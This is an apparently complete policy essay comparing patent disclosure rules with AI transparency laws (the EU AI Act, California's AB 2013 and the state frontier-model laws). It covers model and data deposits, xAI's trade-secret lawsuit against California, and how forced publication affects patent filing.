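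Lawmakers could require applicants to deposit an AI model even when the ordinary disclosure rule doesn't call for one, so that outsiders could inspect it. This would be a new kind of duty, and it might conflict with TRIPS, the international agreement on intellectual property, which bars countries from discriminating between fields of technology. Deposits of microbes cause less difficulty because they are a way of meeting the ordinary rule.

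### What gets in the way

The cost of storage alone would not deter a large developer from keeping a model and its training data. The 681,070 hours of audio used to train OpenAI's Whisper would take up about 78 terabytes uncompressed, at the quality the model uses. At an archive price of roughly $1 per terabyte per month, keeping that audio for 30 years would cost about $28,000. The largest Whisper model has 1.55 billion weights at two bytes each, or 3.1 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Models today can be hundreds of times larger, and running one costs much more than storing it.

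Requiring more disclosure could deter a small company, mainly because of the staff time needed to document the data and clear the rights. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which tripling compliance costs turns a start-up's operating margin from 13% into a loss of 7%. For that to happen, compliance must already have taken a tenth of the firm's revenue, so the example probably exaggerates the effect on a typical software company. It still supports their view that disclosure duties should vary with a company's size.

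Personal data and copyright pose harder problems for an archive of training data. Recordings contain people's voices, and European data protection law in many circumstances lets people demand that whoever holds their data erase it. An archive that complied would no longer hold the full dataset the model learned from. Copyright owners are already suing developers for training on their works, and giving complete copies to anyone who asks would be more difficult to defend than training on them.

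Applicants could avoid the copyright problem by depositing a list of web addresses and captions with a digital fingerprint of each file, so that readers can fetch the files and check that they have the right ones. The German non-profit LAION released a list of links to almost six billion captioned images in 2022, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford reported that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version the following year. The researchers could find the images only because the list was public, but anyone else could have used it to find them too. A patent office that required such lists would have to decide who checks them before release. Links also stop working, so after ten years a deposited list might lead to only part of the data.

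The main worries about depositing model weights are misuse and theft. Someone who has a copy can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copy afterwards. Deposited microbes can be dangerous too. The Budapest Treaty accepts that countries may restrict their movement for reasons of national security, health or the environment, and depositories can decline dangerous kinds. An AI depository could also refuse dangerous models, but those are the models that auditors most want to examine. A depository that held the weights of several leading models would be an obvious target for thieves.

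The patent would also protect the image company less than a patent on a microbe protects its owner. The microbe's owner normally claims the strain itself, so anyone who grows the sample commercially infringes. The image company claims a training method. Someone who obtained its deposited weights and ran the trained network would not perform any of the claimed steps, so in the United States the company might have no patent claim against them. It would have given away its weights, the most valuable part of its work, in return for a patent on the training method.

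### Smaller versions of the idea

Restricting access would remove several of these problems, and Europe's rule on independent experts offers a template. A requester would name an approved auditor, who could examine the dataset or query the weights inside the depository and publish the findings, but could not remove any of the material. Copyright owners and data protection authorities would probably object less to a few inspections on secure machines than to the depository mailing out copies. Europe's expert rule ends when the patent office grants the patent, though, and for AI it would have to last much longer. The auditor would also need to compare the deposit with the product on sale, because the product may have changed if the deposit is, say, three years old.

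Another variant would have applicants prove that the invention works. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a paper in Nature Biotechnology, co-written by Ouellette, on what happens when applicants use AI to draft patents. The researchers tested two specialised drafting tools, Edge and Vaero, and ChatGPT-4o on four fluid-flow technologies, two real and two hypothetical. They recommend requiring inventors to implement at least some version of an invention before filing or else meet stricter disclosure standards, and training examiners with examples of inadequate disclosures. This addresses Ebrahim's worry about imaginary inventions more directly than a data deposit does, because it would push applicants to build something.

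For machine learning, the rule could require a reproducible example consisting of the training code, an openly licensed dataset, the random seed and the expected score. The image company could use its method on a public collection of animal photographs, and anyone could repeat the run on a rented computer. If Europe had had this rule, the patent on furnace wear could hardly have got as far as it did, and Ebara would have had to put its detailed waste-pit example in the application instead of producing it years later to save the patent. An auditor would get a small working copy of the method, enough to test whether the method itself amplifies errors about some groups of people. The example would reveal nothing about the data used to build the company's product. The rule would also deny patents to inventors like Gordon Gould, who described the laser before anyone had built one, unless the law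 kept an exception for them.

Neither variant helps with a patent that goes out of date. Jeanne Fromer, a law professor at New York University, has argued for "dynamic" disclosure, in which a patent owner keeps adding information after filing, for example about products that use the invention. For Whisper, an update could have described how the third version of the large model differed from the one in the patent. More importantly, updates could identify which products use a patented method, the missing information that most limits patents as a tool for auditors.

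Robinson opposes letting applicants use later evidence to show enablement, because they would file before their inventions were ready and hope to fill the gaps afterwards. That objection doesn't apply if updates inform the public but can't be used to show enablement. The remaining questions are cost and honesty. India has long required patent owners to file statements on whether they are using their inventions commercially there, and critics have repeatedly found the statements missing or uninformative. India has rarely imposed penalties for this, and an AI rule would need to.

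Timing would matter too. In the United States, the natural time to require an updated disclosure is when the owner pays to keep the patent in force, but the first such fee is due three and a half years after grant. For the Whisper patent, that is March 2028, more than five years after the model came out. European offices collect renewal fees every year, and that schedule would suit AI much better.

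Morten's proposal for drugs offers a reward instead of a penalty. US law can extend a drug patent by up to five years to make up for time lost in regulatory review. Morten would grant the extension only if the owner agreed to publish some of the late-stage safety and effectiveness data that the regulator already holds. This is the most practical of the updating proposals because the data exists, the regulator has seen it and the reward is valuable, but most AI patents meet none of these conditions.

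### Foreign rivals and copyists

The strongest recent objection to requiring more disclosure is that patents already reveal too much, which builds on Keller's point about intelligence. According to IIPLA's *AI-Driven Analysis Turns Patent Filings into a Global Open-Source Intelligence Resource*, governments, investors and competitors can use AI to read millions of filings together with research papers, grants and hiring records. They can then see where a company is investing, which products it may launch, which technical problems it has not solved and which engineers are worth poaching.

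This objection is stronger for AI because of how patent law works. Anyone in the world can read a published application, but a patent applies only where an office has granted it. OpenAI published its Whisper paper before filing, so it probably can't patent the method in Europe, where developers could then use it without a licence. US law forbids importing goods made abroad by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit held in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) that this rule covers only physical goods, not information. A foreign company that trained a model abroad using a method patented only in the United States, then sold access to it in the United States, might well not infringe the patent.

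Defenders of disclosure reply that publication is a condition of getting a patent, and that a developer that fears foreign readers can keep its method secret instead. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can also have the patent office withhold an application whose publication would harm national security, and roughly 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. The study of the 18-month publication rule also found that companies spent more on research after the rule exposed their applications sooner, although that was before machines could read patents in bulk.

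They could add that most of IIPLA's list has little to do with how much a specification teaches. Inventors' names, filing dates and the choice of subject reveal a company's strategy and its best engineers, and a stricter rule would change none of these. The unsolved problems are an exception, because applicants explain them in the text. More disclosure would make copying easier, though, because details such as preferred settings save a copyist real work. The objection is therefore fairly weak against requiring a reproducible example on public data, stronger against requiring the best settings and close to decisive against requiring public weights.

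Companies can also defeat a stricter rule by writing unclearly. *Patent Obfuscation* (2026), a study that used a language model to rewrite patent abstracts, found obscure writing more common among firms with larger market shares and in more concentrated industries, where firms gain more from concealment. A few companies dominate the most advanced AI, and if lawmakers required them to write more, they might hide the useful parts in a long specification. Auditors could use AI to search it, though, as rivals can. Working code and datasets that anyone can load are harder to obscure than prose.

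### When filing is optional

These duties all begin only when a developer chooses to file for a patent. Ebrahim accepts that enhanced disclosure may push some inventors towards secrecy and others towards patents, and calls for a study of which happens. The earlier filing calculation gives an idea of the scale.

Requiring a public deposit of weights would do the most damage. Filing on the visible product feature had an expected gain of $45 million and a loss of $2 million. If filing also meant giving rivals a model that cost $200 million to train, no sensible developer would do it. A developer's lawyers would more likely claim the feature, refer to "a language model" and leave the model out of the claim, so that no deposit was due. The public would then get less detail about the model than it does now.

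A deposit open only to approved auditors would have a milder effect. Suppose that fees and the risk of theft add $3 million to the loss. For the method that is partly visible in use, the loss would rise from $10 million to $13 million. The expected gain is $15 million, so the developer would still file. It would stop filing if the added loss passed $5 million, and a single leak from the depository could easily raise it above that.

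The reproducible example would be the least burdensome requirement, since a serious applicant has usually run the method already and a tested specification is harder to invalidate. China already expects applicants who claim a model training method to disclose the steps and parameters it needs, so those who file there have much of the material ready. Regular updates would be a greater burden over time, and some owners would let their patents lapse to avoid them. That would be an acceptable result for the public, which could then use the methods freely.

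Rewards don't drive developers away, but they have to be large enough to make a patent worthwhile. A longer patent term is worth little for a training method that its owner may replace within a year. Lower fees are worth even less, because all the official fees for one US patent, from filing to the last renewal, total less than $20,000 for a large company. The hidden training method, which auditors have the least chance of learning about any other way, fell $5 million short of being worth a patent, so waiving those fees would not be enough.

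## Do transparency laws reach what patents leave out?

A stricter patent rule binds only developers that apply for patents. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by tying the disclosure duty to the release of a model, since few developers can make money without releasing one. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that do this. The laws cover several things that patents leave out, including the sources of training data, safety tests and changes after release. But the public mostly gets summaries, and the details go to a regulator or stay with the developer.

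### The EU's file for regulators and summary for the public

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. For models released before then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The duties cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train.

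The fullest document regulators can get is the technical documentation, which the developer must write, keep up to date and give to the Commission's AI Office on request. It covers the architecture, the number of weights, the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them. It also explains where the data came from and how the developer selected it and checked it for bias. This documentation fits the auditor's checklist far better than a patent does, but the public can't read it. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version.

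The developer must publish a summary of its training data, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. It must name the large public datasets it used and list the websites that supplied the most scraped content, up to the top 10% of the domains it scraped. If OpenAI had filled in this template for Whisper, it would have had to identify the main websites that the recordings came from, which its patent does not name. Other parts of the template require much less detail. The middle size range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), so one developer in that range could have used 10,000 times as much text as another. For data licensed from copyright owners, the developer need only say that it has such licences and what type of content they cover. A developer that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary every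 six months, or sooner if the change is important.

The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Officials must keep the trade secrets they receive confidential.

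### California's summary of training data

California's AB 2013 covers anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, with no size threshold. It applies to systems released as far back as January 2022. The developer must post information about the training data on its website before each release or substantial modification. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, how the developer cleaned the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Some systems for security, aircraft and national defence are exempt.

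The law has no exception for trade secrets, and it sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state would probably enforce the law through California's Unfair Competition Law. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

The law's value to an auditor depends on how detailed a "high-level summary" must be. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup explains that an earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset". Legislators softened this requirement because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be proprietary. The firm doubts that one collective summary is enough, since a list of sources would not show which owner supplied which dataset.

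According to Popular AI, OpenAI's published summary covers all its systems together and groups their data into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. It dates the start of collection to around 2018. An auditor trying to explain a fault in one particular model would learn almost nothing from it.

### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and posted a limited summary the next day as a precaution. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it claimed trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes and its methods of cleaning them. It gave the example of legal data. Many developers train on court websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might build a better legal model, and a rival that learned of the source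 could go and get the same data. xAI also argued that customers care about how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit from the summaries.

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. But the case also helps California. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides, and the Court found that disclosing the data could be a taking if the law promised confidentiality when the company submitted it. Disclosing data submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 was not a taking, because companies then knew that the government might disclose their data and could decide whether to sell pesticides on those terms.

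California can argue that developers likewise choose to serve Californians. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, considers this argument much weaker for services offered before the law existed, because their developers can no longer opt out. But Hattingh doubts that the summaries would expose many real secrets. A developer with a clever rule for choosing web pages could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

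In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, and it had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

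xAI came closer with its free-speech argument, that California was forcing it to speak. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning roughly factual information that helps customers choose a product, which US courts protect less strongly than other speech. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so a ruling for California would not end the lawsuit.

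Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company could undo other transparency laws. At the hearing, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports the law, argues that courts should apply a relaxed test to rules requiring accurate information about commercial products. Patent law avoids this problem because nobody has to apply for a patent.

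AI researchers and two policy groups also filed a brief supporting California. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination", where test questions end up in the training set. This matters to auditors, but none of the twelve topics covers it, and a summary like OpenAI's would not reveal it.

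xAI's trade-secret argument and the law's usefulness to auditors depend on the same unsettled point. If broad categories are enough, xAI has little to lose and auditors have little to gain. If California insists on a list of datasets with their owners, auditors could trace some faults to their source, and xAI would have a better claim that rivals could copy its choices.

### Frontier laws in three states

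California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 deal with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes their definitions and requirements as nearly identical. The laws apply to developers of "frontier" models, which in California means models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

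A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a developer in Illinois must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California has the same deadlines. The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. In California, this report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The "system card" that many developers already publish with a new model can meet this requirement.

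Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and sooner if someone is in imminent danger. The term covers events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. It would not cover OpenAI's discovery that most of Whisper's "Welsh" training data was English. The public may not see the reports that developers do file, because California exempts them from its public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

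California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Illinois's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to the government technology supplier Carahsoft. New York's maximum for a first violation is also $1 million. These are small sums for the companies involved. By contrast, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion.

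All three states let developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. California requires the developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the full text for five years. METR negotiated a similar right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted its report. But California's law applies to the developer's own documents and does not settle the dispute between labs and evaluators over what evaluators may publish.

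In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's governor to adopt a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but does not require an independent check on what developers publish. Illinois does require one, and from 2028 large developers there must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

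The public will learn much less than the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the report. The report describes the auditor's methods and states whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. Much of complying means following the developer's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

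### The laws beside a patent

The table uses the earlier list of what an auditor may want. The EU column covers general-purpose models only.

| What an auditor wants | Patent | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 | Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query access | None | The Commission can demand access for an evaluation | None | None for the public |
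| Weights | Not normally | Their number, for regulators on request | Nothing | How the developer protects them from theft |
| Training data | What a reader needs to make the invention work | A public summary with the main scraped websites; more for regulators | A public summary on twelve topics | No specific duty |
| Training procedure | Enough to carry out the claimed method | Methods and design choices, for regulators on request | How the developer cleaned the data and whether it used synthetic data | No specific duty |
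| Evaluation results | Optional, though often useful to the applicant | For regulators on request; more for systemic-risk models | Nothing | A public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Known failures | Rarely required | Serious incidents, to regulators, for systemic-risk models | Nothing | Critical safety incidents, to the state |
| Deployment details | Possible uses | Intended tasks and acceptable uses, for regulators and companies building on the model | How the data serves the system's purpose | Intended uses and restrictions, in public |
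| Changes since release | Nothing after filing | Current documentation; summary updates if training continues | A new summary for each substantial modification | A new report for each substantially modified model |

Transparency laws are most useful for the item in the last row of the table, on which patents offer nothing. Patents are better for the training procedure, because an outsider needs the steps to rebuild a method and test whether it causes bias, and only a patent must disclose them publicly.

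A patent applicant can't redact anything that enablement requires. If the image company's method works only with a particular confidence cut-off, and an engineer couldn't find that value without undue experimentation, the company must disclose it, however valuable it is. If the company refuses, it risks losing the patent, though it can choose not to apply. A developer covered by SB 53 must publish a framework and a report, but it can redact the cut-off if it is a trade secret. The EU mostly handles secrets by having developers give them to officials in confidence. AB 2013 has neither protection, which is why xAI challenged it.

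Smaller or more specialised developers may not have to report anything. The image company's recogniser labels pictures and doesn't generate anything, so AB 2013 would probably not apply to it, and the company is too small for the frontier laws. The state laws would likewise not cover a criminal risk score like COMPAS. The EU covers such tools separately. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) lists employment, credit scoring and law enforcement among the "high-risk" uses that face strict rules on documentation and human oversight. The EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027.

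### What forced publication does to patent filing

A law that forces a developer to publish a method reduces the value of keeping it secret. In the earlier calculation, the developer kept its training method secret because the $10 million loss from filing exceeded the expected gain of $5 million. Suppose a transparency law required the developer to publish details that account for $6 million of that loss. It would lose this amount whether or not it filed, so filing would cost it only another $4 million and would become worthwhile.

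No current transparency law makes a developer publish the central idea of a training method. Disclosure rules would most plausibly push developers toward patents for ways of cleaning data or producing synthetic data, because California's AB 2013 covers both topics. If California required xAI to describe its cleaning methods in detail, a patent might be the only way left to protect those methods.

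Publication can also make a patent impossible. Patent offices compare each claim with the prior art, which is broadly everything available to the public before the filing date and can include the applicant's own website. Suppose a developer releases a model with a summary explaining that a small model scored every web page and kept the best tenth. The developer could still apply for a US patent on that method within the one-year grace period, but in Europe it would normally be too late. The safest course is to file before each release, which favours companies with patent lawyers on hand.

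A vague summary is less likely to block a later patent. A claim lacks novelty only if a single earlier document discloses everything in it, and "we filtered the data for quality" discloses very little. An examiner could still combine that sentence with other documents to argue that the method was obvious. Redacted text and confidential reports to regulators normally don't count as prior art, so a developer that is allowed to redact can leave a method out of its report and apply for a patent later.

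Medicine has examples of this risk. In *Salix v. Norwich* (2024), the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling that patent claims to a dose of a drug for irritable bowel syndrome were obvious, based partly on an outline of an earlier clinical trial on a public register. The outline dates from 2005, before the current US requirement that drug companies register most such trials. A trial outline states the drug, dose and disease, which may be most of what the company later wants to claim. AI summaries are much less specific, so the risk to developers is probably smaller.

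Evidence that AI transparency laws might push companies toward patents is indirect. The economist Ivan Png found that companies obtained fewer patents after US states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which generally strengthened protection for secrets. The drop was largest in the first year. If stronger protection for secrets draws companies away from patents, weaker protection should push some of them back. But Png studied all kinds of business secrets, while the AI laws expose only a few.

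Patent counts can't yet show how AI developers have responded to AB 2013. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and an application first filed that day would normally become public in July 2027. Even then, a rise in filings would be hard to attribute to AB 2013, because the US patent office had become more receptive to AI claims with *Desjardins*, a few months before the law took effect.
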